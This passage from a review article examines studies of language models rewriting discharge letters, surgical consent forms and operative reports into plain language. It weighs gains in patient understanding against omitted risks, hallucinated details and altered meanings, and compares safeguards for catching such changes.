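### The case for rewriting

Leaving the original records unchanged is also risky. Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, cite estimates that up to 78% of patients misunderstand key parts of their hospital care and discharge instructions. About half of patients who take several medicines misinterpret at least one dosage instruction.

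Forty-eight trained patient actors each read a fictional discharge letter from the earlier study and GPT-4's version of it, in random order, and answered open questions with the letter still in front of them. They missed 34.8% of the safety information with the original and 24.3% with GPT-4's version. The improvement was largest for medicines, where they fully reported 50.8% of the items with the original and 66.9% with GPT-4's version.

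However, this comparison leaves out five of the 72 safety items because GPT-4 had dropped them from its letters. If those five count as missed, the rate for GPT-4's letters rises to about

$$\frac{0.243 \times 67 + 5}{72} \approx 0.30$$

or 30%. If readers of the originals missed the five at their average rate, the advantage of the GPT-4 letters would fall from about 10 percentage points to about 5. Holderried and colleagues also ran the analysis with all 72 items and found the same overall pattern. The benefit therefore seems real, but omissions may cancel out a good part of it.

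Larger studies also found better understanding. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) gave 341 Italian adults either a fictional discharge letter or GPT-4's version of it, depending on whether their age was odd or even. The median score on a five-point test was 2 with the original and 4 with GPT-4's version. Among people with no healthcare background, the medians were 1 and 3.5. Two doctors on the team found no invented content in GPT-4's version.

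The two letters were almost equally readable on an Italian scale where higher means easier, with 49.9 for the original and 48.6 for the rewrite. The scores therefore did not reflect the large improvement in understanding. Readability formulas can also give a text a better score when it loses a safety warning. The rewrite did not make people significantly better at finding the date of their follow-up appointment, either in this group or among 791 medical and nursing students.

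People who find medical information hardest to understand may gain the most from plain-language records. In *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025), adults read two original discharge notes and two that GPT-4 had put into plain language. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries*, scores on four multiple-choice questions were 1.2 points higher with the plain versions. The gains were larger for Black and Hispanic participants and for people who knew less about health. But only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished, and those who dropped out were disproportionately Black and had less education, so the results may not apply to many of the patients who most need help.

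The evidence on clinic letters is weaker. Sheldon, Wadodkar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, reviewed seven studies and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. They report that the letters preserved between 10% and 100% of the information, but the 10% figure comes from a study in which ChatGPT wrote letters from hypothetical scenarios. Only two of the studies tested rewrites of real letters.

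One of these, *Evaluating ChatGPT for converting clinic letters into patient-friendly language* (Cork and Hopcroft, 2025), reports that all the patient representatives preferred the AI versions and that 23 letters contained no hallucinations or missing key details. With so few letters, the true share containing such an error could still be as high as about 12%. In the other, GPT-3.5 rewrote 70 letters from hand surgery clinics. It kept the clinical content but made the letters harder to read and added emotional touches, as it did in the psychiatric notes.

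### Trials with real patients

Much of the research published in 2025 and 2026 tested GPT-4 or older models, often on letters from 2023 and 2024. Current models would probably omit and invent less, but these studies can't show how much less. The studies also didn't follow patients who acted on a rewritten letter at home, so they don't show whether a wrong dose or an omitted appointment caused harm, or whether the better understanding they found improved patients' health.

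Trials in hospitals could fill this gap. NYU Langone Health's randomised trial, *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries*, gave some patients AI-generated discharge instructions in addition to the standard documents. Its registry entry listed it as completed by June 2025, but the results do not appear to be public. Under *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study plan from July 2026, the treating doctor checks each simplified document and records any errors, including omitted follow-up appointments and treatments that nobody discussed with the patient.

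*Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes two more randomised trials, in which neurosurgery patients in Dresden receive plain versions of their documents before a consultation. Medical staff validate these versions first, so the trials will measure the effect of checked documents, not of the unchecked text patients get when they paste a discharge summary into a chatbot at home.

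## Surgical consent forms simplified by AI

A surgical consent form describes a proposed operation and records the patient's agreement to it. It should explain the risks, the expected benefits and the alternatives, which may include having no operation. Patients sign the form while they can still refuse, so if a model drops or softens a risk when simplifying it, a patient may agree to an operation they would otherwise have turned down.

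Hospitals have good reason to want simpler consent forms. Most American forms require a college reading level, while the average adult reads at the level of an eighth-grader (aged 13 or 14), according to *Bridging the literacy gap for surgical consents* (Ali, Connolly and colleagues, 2024).

### What the law requires patients to know

The leading British decision on consent, the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), concerned a birth in 1999. Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes and is just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby. Diabetic mothers face a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders cannot pass through the pelvis. Montgomery's obstetrician did not mention this risk to her. The obstetrician thought serious injury to the baby very unlikely, and expected most women who heard of the risk to ask for a caesarean section. The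 baby's shoulder got stuck, and a lack of oxygen in the 12 minutes before delivery caused cerebral palsy. A planned caesarean would have prevented his injuries.

Two Scottish courts ruled against Montgomery, largely because other doctors considered it acceptable not to tell her about the risk. The Supreme Court ruled for her, and she received £5.25 million, according to New Law Journal's *End of "medical paternalism"* (2015).

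Doctors must now take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. The UK Supreme Court repeated this rule in its summary of *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board*, a later appeal about which alternatives doctors must discuss. According to a barristers' summary, PNBA's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant.

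A rare risk can be material. Severe oxygen loss from a trapped umbilical cord follows fewer than 0.1% of cases of shoulder dystocia, so even with a 10% risk of dystocia, it would affect fewer than one birth in 10,000. Someone shortening a leaflet by removing the least likely events would remove this one among the first.

Montgomery's obstetrician told her that a vaginal delivery was possible and that staff would perform a caesarean if difficulties arose during labour. A model asked for plain language could well produce a similar sentence. It is short and clear, but it leaves out what the difficulties might be, how often they happen and what they could do to the baby.

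The form is only part of the consent process. A surgeon can explain in conversation what the form omits, and Ali and colleagues cite estimates that between 1% and 45% of patients read these forms in full. But patients immediately forget 40% to 80% of what clinicians tell them, according to research cited in *Large Language Model−Based Chatbot vs Surgeon-Generated Informed Consent Documentation for Common Procedures* (Decker, Trang and colleagues, 2023). A form lets patients check the risks again at home, and after a complication it may be the best evidence of what the surgeon said.

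### Liver surgery forms from seven Korean hospitals

*Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the standard consent forms for liver resection, the removal of part of the liver, from seven South Korean institutions. The prompt asked ChatGPT-4o to rewrite each form so that a seventh-grader could easily understand it, while "ensuring that all essential information is retained". It left the model to decide which information was essential.

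Seven specialists in liver resection then rated the originals and the rewrites without knowing which was which, and at least two specialists rated each document. The rating categories came from Decker and colleagues, whose scale gives 3 for complete, 2 for incomplete, 1 for absent and 0 for incorrect. KReaD and Natmal are Korean readability scores, and lower scores mean easier text.

| Average | Original | ChatGPT-4o's version |
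|---|---|---|
| KReaD | 1,777 | 1,335.6 |
| Natmal | 1,452.3 | 1,245.3 |
| Words | 1,487 | 1,113 |
| Rating for risks | 2.29 | 1.92 |
| Rating for benefits | 2.14 | 2.07 |
| Rating for alternatives | 2.14 | 1.93 |
| Overall impression | 2.21 | 1.71 |

Readability clearly improved, but readability formulas cannot detect lost content. The evidence that the ratings fell is weaker. When Oh and colleagues compared the seven pairs of average scores, none of the four ratings changed significantly, though the result for risks was close (P = 0.06). A second analysis, which accounted for differences between hospitals and between reviewers, found significant falls in the ratings for risks and overall impression.

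The rating for risks fell at six of the seven hospitals and rose at one, where all the other ratings rose too. This suggests a pattern, but seven forms are too few to predict with much confidence how the rating would change for another form.

Oh and colleagues also examined the risk section of the form whose risk score had fallen most. ChatGPT-4o had generally kept the list of complications but had often cut their context, severity, consequences and treatment. For major risks such as liver failure and ascites (a build-up of fluid in the abdomen), it often left out details such as the conditions that make them more likely, the problems they can lead to, and how doctors prevent and manage them.

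In an invented example, the original sentence is "Liver failure is much more likely in patients with cirrhosis and can be fatal," and the simplified version becomes "Your liver may not work well after surgery." The new sentence is true and still covers liver failure in some form, but a patient with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) no longer learns that their risk is higher. This higher risk may be the most important part of the original sentence under the *Montgomery* test, which depends on the patient's position. Omitting the consequences can also cause medical harm, because a patient who has never heard of ascites may not report a swelling abdomen.

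This kind of loss may explain an apparent contradiction in the paper. According to its abstract, the specialists found no explicit omissions and only thought the text too simple and less professional, but its discussion describes omitted details. Both can be true if the specialists looked for missing complications and there were none.

A less worrying explanation is that they disliked the style. Short sentences and everyday words would have made the rewrites easy to recognise, and a surgeon may mark down a text as unprofessional even if a patient would welcome it. But style is not the whole explanation, because the rewrites also left details out of the risk section. Oh and colleagues did not ask patients to read either version, so they could not tell whether patients would understand more of a simpler form, even with details missing, or whether the rewrites would cause any harm.

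ChatGPT-4o seems to have moved every form towards a similar length. The originals ranged from 996 to 2,581 words, and the rewrites from 875 to 1,349. The longest form had the largest cut, losing 48% of its words, while one of the shorter ones lost 5%. The longest form's ratings fell in all four categories. However, the form with the largest fall in its risk rating lost only 17% of its words, so the size of the cut does not reliably predict how far ratings fall.

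Korean law's "duty of explanation" requires enough detail on risks, benefits and alternatives. Oh and colleagues warn that an oversimplified form could fail to meet this duty. They did not have a lawyer assess the rewrites.

### Why an American study reached the opposite conclusion

Ali and colleagues had reported a much better result a year earlier. In April 2023, they asked GPT-4 to convert consent forms from 15 American academic medical centres to the average American reading level, "still preserving the same content and meaning". The median Flesch-Kincaid grade fell from 13.9, the level of a first-year college student, to 8.9. Three doctors compared each rewrite with its original and agreed that the content was comparable in all 15. A malpractice defence lawyer found that both versions of every form met the same standard of legal sufficiency.

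| | Ali and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forms | 15 general forms for any procedure | 7 forms for liver resection |
| Language | English | Korean |
| Model | GPT-4 | ChatGPT-4o |
| Target reading level | Average American adult | Seventh grade |
| Reduction in words | 26% (medians) | 25% (averages) |
| Reviewers | Three doctors and a lawyer, all authors of the paper | Seven liver resection specialists |
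| Did reviewers know which version was new? | Yes | No |
| Judgment | Comparable or not | Scores in four categories |

The kind of form probably explains much of the difference between the verdicts. The amount of shortening does not, since both models cut about a quarter of the words. A general form covers matters common to all operations, such as trainee doctors taking part, and leaves the specific risks to the surgeon. It does not include information about which patients are most likely to develop liver failure, so a model cannot remove that information when simplifying the form.

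Reviewers who only judge whether two forms are comparable can also overlook a small loss of detail that a separate score for the risk section would record. A fall from 2.29 to 1.92 might well have passed as "comparable". The doctors in the American study were assessing their own project and knew which text GPT-4 had produced. Their judgment may still be right, but their unanimous approval of all 15 forms is weaker evidence than approval from independent reviewers who didn't know which text was which. The lawyer's finding is also limited, because a rewrite can be as sufficient as the original even if the original was inadequate.

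One of the American study's examples of good simplification is debatable. GPT-4 replaced "respiratory failure" with "losing ability to breathe". Most patients will understand the new phrase better, but someone in respiratory failure is often still breathing, though too poorly to get enough oxygen. The change seems acceptable in a general form, but a patient reading a form for lung surgery might want to know that respiratory failure includes weeks on a ventilator as well as sudden suffocation.

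It is unclear how much the language contributed. Models learn mostly from English text, which could put Korean forms at a disadvantage, but Oh and colleagues note that their results resemble findings in English. The American College of Surgeons' *Surgeons Work to Improve AI Simplification of Consent Forms Across Languages* (2026) cites a study of English and Spanish forms by Morgan Pettigrew and colleagues, subtitled "1-Size Does Not Fit All". To isolate the effect of language, researchers would need to simplify the same forms in two languages and have the same kind of reviewers score them.

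Other small studies also had conflicting results. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviews one in which ChatGPT's simplified information about ear, nose and throat surgery was 43.6% more readable but 11.6% lower in quality. In another, on urology, ChatGPT lowered the reading level of its answers from twelfth grade to between seventh and eighth grade, and their quality stayed high. In both studies, ChatGPT simplified its own text rather than a hospital's form.

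No published test appears to count the risks lost when a current model simplifies a surgical consent form. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, searched the literature up to the end of July 2026 and found that direct evidence on AI and surgical consent was still limited to simulations and document analyses. Newer models would very likely preserve more than GPT-4o did. But if the prompt asks only for the essential details, even a better model has to guess which ones a particular patient would consider significant.

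### Consent texts that AI wrote from nothing

In several studies cited in support of AI consent forms, the model wrote its text without an existing form to rewrite. These studies show what models tend to include, but not how faithfully models preserve a form that a hospital has already approved.

Decker and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 explain the risks, benefits and alternatives of six common operations, and compared its explanations with 30 texts that surgeons had written for real patients. Surgeons scored each text on the 0–3 scale without knowing its source.

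| Category | Surgeons | ChatGPT-3.5, writing from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Benefits | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Alternatives | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Overall impression | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The chatbot did better mainly because the surgeons had written little about benefits and alternatives. Some had recorded only that they had discussed these with the patient. The reviewers found something inaccurate in three of the surgeons' 30 texts and in none of the chatbot's six, though six texts are too few to show that it is reliable. The chatbot had no advantage on risks, where both sources scored below "incomplete" on average.

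Ali and colleagues also had GPT-4 write five forms from scratch, for operations ranging from appendix removal to brain surgery. All five scored 20 out of 20 on a standard rubric, but the three doctors who scored them had also approved the simplified forms. Surgeons in each specialty asked for no changes.

In a newer study, *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for invented facts as well as missing ones. They gave DeepSeek-V4-pro the anonymised records of 70 patients at a Beijing hospital who had received targeted therapies for rheumatic diseases. These drugs act on particular parts of the immune system and can cause serious infections. The model wrote a consent text from each record, and the researchers compared it with the one the patient's doctor had written.

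| Texts with at least one error of this kind | DeepSeek-V4-pro, writing from nothing | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 19 of 70 (27%) | 0 of 70 |
| Omission | 6 of 70 (9%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| Inaccuracy | 7 of 70 (10%) | 5 of 70 (7%) |

Physicians omitted more than the model did, but that difference could be due to chance, while the difference in hallucinations almost certainly was not. The model's hallucinations were typically plausible inferences presented as facts about the patient. For example, a patient who had never taken an older drug might read that it had already failed, and then see the new drug as the only option left.

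The AI texts nevertheless received higher overall scores, a median of 60 against 50, and did much better on alternatives. The three specialists who scored the texts had the patients' records in front of them, yet they gave both groups a median of 4 for fidelity to the record. Two other doctors found the hallucinations by tracing every clinical statement back to its source. This is another reason for caution about the general judgments of comparability in the American study, though Ali and colleagues' forms contained no patient records for GPT-4 to misstate.

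A text can also name a complication but mislead patients about how common it is. Sheldon and colleagues describe a study of consent letters for cosmetic operations in which ChatGPT called every complication "rare", including common ones. Checking only whether each complication is listed would miss this error. Measured coverage also depends on the checklist used. ChatGPT-4's letters covered 99% of the complications on the website of the American Society of Plastic Surgeons, but only 52% of those in the society's consent documents.

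*The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Readability and Quality* (Ryu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) covers the same society's forms and describes a "conversion" that cut the average form from 5,257 words to 959. But the prompt only asked ChatGPT-3.5 to generate a patient-friendly form for a named procedure, so here too it wrote the form without the original text.

One sample covers breast reconstruction with a tissue expander, a temporary implant that stretches the skin. The society's form warns patients not to have an MRI scan while the expander is in place, because most expanders contain a magnet that the scanner could move or heat. ChatGPT's list of risks does not mention MRI. A patient who relied on it might not think to tell MRI staff about the expander.

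Ryu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT improved readability while maintaining accuracy. Average quality scores were indeed similar, but their scale could hardly have detected the missing warning. A form earned a point for describing the likelihood of any one risk specific to the procedure, so it could lose many risks and still earn that point.

### When a model adds a missing clause

Hospitals' original forms also have gaps. At one of the Korean hospitals, the original form scored 1 for alternatives, which means "absent" on Decker and colleagues' scale. ChatGPT-4o's rewrite also scored 1, so it had apparently preserved a serious fault. At another hospital, the rewrite raised the score for alternatives from 2 to 3. The model may have explained the existing options better or added a new one, but it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

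In *Optimization of University Counseling Consent Forms With Large Language Models*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill such gaps. They collected 33 Chinese consent forms for student counselling, 32 of them from universities, and had GPT-5 and Grok-4 rewrite each one. They instructed the models to preserve key information and supplement it, in line with ethical guidelines and Chinese law.

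Five experts scored the forms on 20 topics, including confidentiality, fees and complaints. For each topic, they considered whether the form covered it as a separate item, how specific the form was, and whether it gave a procedure people could follow. The average total rose from 45.3 out of 100 to 52.5 with GPT-5 and 55.5 with Grok-4, and greater specificity accounted for about two thirds of each gain. Grok-4 also made the forms about 40% longer. Ten student volunteers rated both models' versions as clearer and easier to understand than the originals, but did not take a comprehension test.

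These scores do not establish that the new details were true, and Luo and colleagues did not systematically check the rewrites for factual or legal accuracy. They gave the models no legal texts and no access to a university's local procedures, such as its emergency contacts. On a scale that rewards specific statements, an invented deadline for answering complaints could score higher than a vague but accurate promise to answer them.

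The scores for usable procedures hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring because it is what one would expect if the models mostly refrained from inventing local arrangements. Luo and colleagues suggest that the models' caution may be part of the reason, along with the missing local information. They also cite the Korean liver study as evidence that simplification preserves quality, but this is less convincing because that study's ratings for risks and overall impression fell.

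Whether an added clause improves a form depends partly on its subject. "Any operation can cause an infection" is true at every hospital, and a surgeon can approve it at a glance. A statement about the institution is riskier. For example, a model might add a promise on a university counselling form that counsellors will never contact a student's parents. If the university's policy allows them to do so in a crisis, a student may reveal something because they believed the promise.

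Surgeons can destroy some small liver tumours with heat instead of cutting them out, so a model might reasonably add this option to a consent form that lists no alternatives. The addition would be accurate as general medical information, but it could offer a patient with a large tumour a treatment they cannot have.

When someone has asked only for simpler wording, all of these clauses should count as errors until a responsible clinician has checked and adopted them. This strict rule would exclude some additions that help patients, but a hospital that wants them can request them explicitly, as Luo and colleagues did, and have someone check each one.

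Even a strictly faithful simplification keeps the original form's omissions. An accurate plain-language version of a form that never mentions caesarean section would have left Montgomery as badly informed as before. Simplifying a form and finding its gaps are both worth doing, but they are easier to check as separate tasks. Xie and colleagues likewise see a role for models in checking whether a form covers the required topics, and recommend that a draft state "information not provided" where the record lacks the information.

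Koliou and colleagues offer a sample instruction that follows this approach. It tells the model to use only an approved leaflet, keep all material risks, benefits and alternatives, and preserve every number and time period. If information is missing, the model should report this and refer the question to the surgical team. This is more precise than the Korean study's request to keep "all essential information", although the model still has to recognise which risks are material. Koliou and colleagues present the instruction as an unvalidated practical example, and want clinicians to check the result for omissions and factual errors before patients see it.

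## Operative reports put into plain language

An operative report is the surgeon's account of an operation, written or dictated afterwards. It names the procedure and the side of the body, describes what the surgeon found and any complications, and lists any implants, drains or stents left in the patient. *Language Models for Multilabel Document Classification of Surgical Concepts* calls such reports the most thorough narrative of a surgical case in the electronic record.

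Ward staff use the operative report to see which drain to watch and when a stent must be removed. The next surgeon learns from it where the scar tissue is and which organs are missing. Hospital coders use it for billing, and courts treat it as evidence. *Non-diagnostic generative artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* (Karni, Attal and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI writing tools in ear, nose and throat medicine, ranks operative notes as the highest-risk use it examined. If a note names the wrong side or device, the error may go unnoticed at first and then stay in the record for years.

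Researchers have mostly tested plain-language versions of operative reports written for patients, with the original still on file. A wrong detail in one can still reach a doctor, because doctors ask patients about earlier operations, and a patient at a new hospital may have only the plain version to show. A surgeon who lets a model polish the official report takes a bigger risk, because everyone then works from the model's wording.

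### Twenty gynaecological reports

Riedel, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐driven simplification of surgical reports in gynecologic oncology*, believed they were the first to test GPT-4 on this task. They gave it the German reports of 20 patients who had open abdominal surgery at a Munich hospital in 2024, for conditions ranging from fibroids (benign growths of the uterus) to ovarian cancer. They asked for a "simplified version of the report to improve understanding for non-professionals", but didn't specify what had to stay.

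Eighteen of the 20 patients said they understood GPT-4's version well or very well, and 18 said they understood the original poorly or very poorly. But the researchers did not test the patients' understanding, so a patient who confidently believed a mistake in GPT-4's version would have counted as a success.

Three specialists who had not taken part in the operations rated the rewrites from 1 to 5. The median rating was 5 for ease of understanding, 4 for conciseness, 3 for both relevance and accuracy, and 2 for completeness.

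In *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, Pan (2026) appears to overstate these results, writing that studies in gynaecological oncology and otorhinolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine) improved readability while keeping high expert-rated accuracy. A median of 3 out of 5 is not high, and Riedel and colleagues report that their experts were concerned about a lack of medical precision. Pan probably meant their study, but this isn't certain because the reference for the gynaecological study leads to a different paper, about extracting data from lung surgery records.

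Riedel and colleagues print both versions of one passage from the report of an operation for suspected cancer. The adnexa are the ovary and fallopian tube on one side.

| Original report | GPT-4's version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A tumour mass "involves the left adnexa" and part of the small bowel, including the inside of the bowel | A larger mass "near" the left adnexa and the lower small bowel | Alteration: "involves" becomes "near". Omission: the inside of the bowel |
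| "A hardened lymph node" on the left | "The lymph nodes in your left pelvic area were enlarged" | Alteration: one node becomes several, and hard becomes large |
| Diaphragm, liver, spleen and the lining behind the uterus are clear | Liver, spleen "and other abdominal areas appeared normal" | Strengthened claim: the named areas become an open-ended group |
| Uterus and right adnexa appear normal | Not named | Omission |
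| "A suspicious structure on the gallbladder" | The gallbladder "showed suspicious changes" | The doubt survives |

The passage is a close translation from German, so the translator may have introduced small differences in tone, but translation does not explain the change from one node to several. A patient who reads about enlarged nodes may think the cancer has spread further than the surgeon recorded. If the surgeon removed part of the bowel, the word "near" also makes it harder for the patient to understand why.

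The paper presents the passage as an example of simpler language. By its count, the rewrite cut the report from 588 words to 361 and from 91 technical terms to 3. Its analysis of this report also counts clauses but does not discuss the lymph nodes.

Riedel and colleagues suggest that the low completeness score may be inherent to simplifying, not a flaw. They are partly right, since few patients need to know which thread the surgeon used to close the wound. But a completeness score drops by the same amount whether the text fails to mention the thread or an ovary, so it can't show whether GPT-4 left out the right details.

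### Two more favourable studies

Kılıçtaş, Gül and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs simplify operative notes?*, had six models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek and Microsoft Copilot) simplify 39 fictional notes on ear, nose and throat operations. Two physicians rated the rewrites for medical accuracy and clarity. GPT-4 scored highest for accuracy and GPT-4o for clarity. The researchers conclude that these models simplify medical texts effectively, but that medical experts must verify every output.

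Riedel and colleagues deliberately kept the abbreviations, typing errors and ambiguities of a busy surgical department in the reports they gave GPT-4. Without these, fictional notes are an easier test than real ones.

The best results come from Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*. They gave ChatGPT 4.0 five German hospital documents, including one operative report, and told it to write for a reading age of 11 to 12, keep all clinically relevant information and invent nothing. They ran the prompt ten times on each document and checked every version against a list of the original's findings, diagnoses, procedures and results. They found no information missing from any version.

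The researchers then picked one complete version of each document and tested it on people with no medical training. Readers of the simplified operative report answered 92.9% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 75.2% for readers of the original. This is stronger evidence of understanding than Riedel and colleagues' questionnaire, but it applies to a rewrite that people had already checked.

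The narrower prompt may explain why Stephan and colleagues found no losses while Riedel and colleagues' experts found many. But the two studies also used different documents and looked for errors in different ways, so they can't show whether the prompt made the difference. Rewriting one operative report ten times tests the model's consistency, but not its accuracy on reports that involve both sides of the body, an abandoned step or an uncertain finding. Even for that one report, ten rewrites without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%, since 0.74^10 ≈ 0.05. Stephan and colleagues also acknowledge that independent medical experts did not validate the meaning of every output.

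### Instructions for going home after surgery

Surgical discharge instructions tell patients how to care for the wound, which medicines to take, how much they may move and when to call for help. In *Natural Language Processing Improves Postoperative Discharge Instructions*, Reaver, Siddabattula and Pereira collected 12 orthopaedic documents from a large academic hospital between March and May 2025 and had ChatGPT-4 rewrite 52 excerpts. The average reading level fell from grade 9.8 to 7.5. Understandability scores rose from 63.6% to 87.9%, and actionability scores, which measure how clearly a text tells readers what to do, rose from 44.4% to 73.6%.

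The gain in actionability probably matters most to patients recovering alone at home after a knee replacement. But none of these measures compares the new instructions with the old ones, and a model can make a text more actionable by adding steps the surgeon never specified. It can also remove a prohibition while simplifying the text. In an invented example, a model changes "Do not put weight on your right leg until your surgeon clears you" to "Rest your right leg as much as you can", and the patient walks on a newly repaired bone.

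According to JAMA Surgery's (2025) announcement of a study in the journal, language models made surgical instructions about as readable as human editors did while staying faithful to the original text, though physician oversight was still necessary. Karni and colleagues also consider discharge documents a better use of AI than operative notes, provided clinicians review them. They worry mainly that smooth prose makes warnings less prominent, such as advice on when to seek urgent help for bleeding, which can start days after throat surgery.

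Many hospitals give the same instructions to everyone who has a particular operation. A mistake in a standard sheet can therefore reach hundreds of patients. But the hospital needs to check the sheet only once, so a slow and careful comparison is practical, whereas every operative report needs its own check.

### How many reports it takes to find a rare error

High average and median accuracy ratings can hide a serious error in one patient's report. Suppose specialists rate 20 rewritten reports for accuracy. Nineteen get a perfect 5, and one gets a 1 because it names the wrong ovary. The average is still 4.8 and the median is 5.

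Riedel and colleagues' accuracy scores varied by only one point, so no rewrite stood out as much worse than the rest. But they defined accuracy as whether the facts agreed with the scientific literature and the statements were logical. "We removed your right ovary" meets that definition even if the surgeon removed the left one. The specialists had the original reports, though, so they may have marked such errors down anyway.

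Now suppose that one rewrite in 200 contains a dangerous error, such as a reversed side. If errors are independent, the chance that a sample of n reports includes at least one is

$$1 - 0.995^n$$

| Reports in the sample | Chance of including at least one such error |
|---|---|
| 20 (as in Riedel and colleagues) | 10% |
| 39 (as in Kılıçtaş and colleagues, for each model) | 18% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 598 | 95% |

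Someone would have to check about 600 reports to be reasonably sure of seeing an error this rare at least once. A department that performs 2,000 operations a year would have about ten such errors in that time.

The table assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice half, the required sample doubles to about 1,200. This concern is realistic. When GPT-4 changed low blood pressure to high in a medicine guideline, at least one of the three pharmacists checking it did not report the change. The sample must also contain the kind of detail being checked. Six of Riedel and colleagues' 20 operations were for fibroids of the uterus, a single organ in the middle of the body, so there were fewer chances to confuse left and right.

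Research on radiology reports is much larger in scale. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a systematic review, found 38 studies with 12,922 simplified reports. The three studies of operative reports used 60 originals in total, 39 of them fictional. Stephan and colleagues' checklist came closest to a line-by-line comparison, but it covered one operation. None of the three studies provides a line-by-line error count for a large set of real operative reports.

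### Small words that later decisions depend on

Confusing left and right matters most when a patient has lost one of a pair of organs. Suppose a surgeon removes a woman's left ovary, but her plain-language report lists the right. Two years later she arrives at an emergency department with sudden pain on the right and says she has no ovary there. The doctor may then rule out a twisted ovary, which needs urgent surgery. GPT-4 kept "left" both times in the passage that Riedel and colleagues print. Karni and colleagues list wrong sides among the recurring errors in AI documentation, but their review mostly covers notes that AI drafted, not rewrites.

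Surgeons record negative findings to show that they looked. "No bowel injury seen" affects how quickly ward staff suspect a leak when a patient develops a fever, and a clear diaphragm can help determine the stage of an ovarian cancer. A model can drop such a finding, as GPT-4 did with the diaphragm, or reverse it. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* describes a reversal outside surgery, in which GPT-4 reported a negative eye-movement examination as positive. Doctors use this examination to look for stroke in dizzy patients, and a doctor who believed the summary might order an unnecessary brain scan.

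"Cannot be excluded" is hard to put into plain language because it means neither yes nor no. If a surgeon writes that an injury to the ureter cannot be excluded, a patient who has pain in her side the following week needs a scan. If the rewrite tells her that the ureter was not injured, she may take painkillers and wait. Karni and colleagues warn of a similar change in clinic letters, where "observation is reasonable" may become "no intervention is needed". Rewriting doesn't always remove such doubt. In Munich, GPT-4 kept the doubt about the suspicious gallbladder.

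Operative reports also mix what the surgeon planned with what the surgeon did. A team may plan to remove lymph nodes but stop because of bleeding. If the rewrite lists the removal as done, the patient may believe the nodes were tested and clear. A new oncologist who relies on her account may then not realise the cancer was never fully staged. Karni and colleagues describe confusing intended with completed actions as a known failure of AI-assisted operative reports. The emergency department study found similar errors. In one summary, GPT-4 gave an interim plan to wait for laboratory results and psychiatric advice as the final plan, although the doctors had since judged the patient safe to go home.

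A surgeon planning another spinal operation needs to know about old screws, and MRI staff need to know about any metal before a scan. A plain-language version can easily leave out implants and earlier operations because they may seem like background. The hospital's file should include them, but a patient who moves abroad may arrive without it.

### No documented injury so far

None of these studies documents an injury caused by a rewritten operative report or rewritten surgical discharge instructions, but their designs made them very unlikely to find one. Riedel and colleagues questioned patients an average of 3.5 days after surgery and excluded those whose recovery was too complicated for them to complete the questionnaire. Kılıçtaş and colleagues used fictional patients, Stephan and colleagues' participants read about someone else's operation, and Reaver and colleagues only scored texts.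 Pan also finds no trial measuring how language models used for surgical documentation affect patient outcomes.

This harm is therefore a concern, but nobody has a good estimate of how likely it is. Current models very likely make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-4 did. An injury would also be hard to trace to the rewritten report. If the woman with the missing ovary tells her doctor the wrong side, the doctor will probably record it as her own report and may never ask where she read it.

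## Which checks catch a changed meaning

Some safeguards limit what a model can change during a rewrite, and others help people find changes afterwards. The table shows which errors each safeguard can prevent or reveal.

| Safeguard | Addition | Alteration | Omission | Strengthened claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded request | Makes it rarer | Makes it rarer | Makes it rarer | Makes it rarer |
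| Display of every change | Shows it | Shows it | Shows it | Shows it |
| Placeholders | No | Protected items only | Protected items only | No |
| Comparison of numbers and negations | Only with a number or negation | Only with a number or negation | Only with a number or negation | No |
| Second model | Often | Often | Seldom | Little tested |
| Human review | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Little tested |

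### Limiting the request and displaying the changes

A request that limits what the model may change can make all four errors rarer, but it doesn't reveal the ones that still occur. The best evidence is Chen and Chen's experiment, in which a request to fix only grammar left the tone of short messages almost unchanged. A general request for accuracy is not a substitute, since it made overgeneral summaries more common.

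Telling the model which details to preserve probably helps. The most successful prompt that Asgari and colleagues describe for consultation notes required the model to label every medical problem as active, suspected, confirmed, past or unknown. The labels target strengthened claims, such as a suspected problem reported as confirmed, because a doctor can check which label the model chose. Major errors fell with this prompt, but other instructions changed too, so the effect of the labels alone is unknown.

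Showing every change makes the remaining errors visible. Ordinary software lines up the original and the rewrite and marks each word as unchanged, inserted, replaced or deleted. If "possible stroke" becomes "stroke", the reviewer sees that "possible" was deleted.

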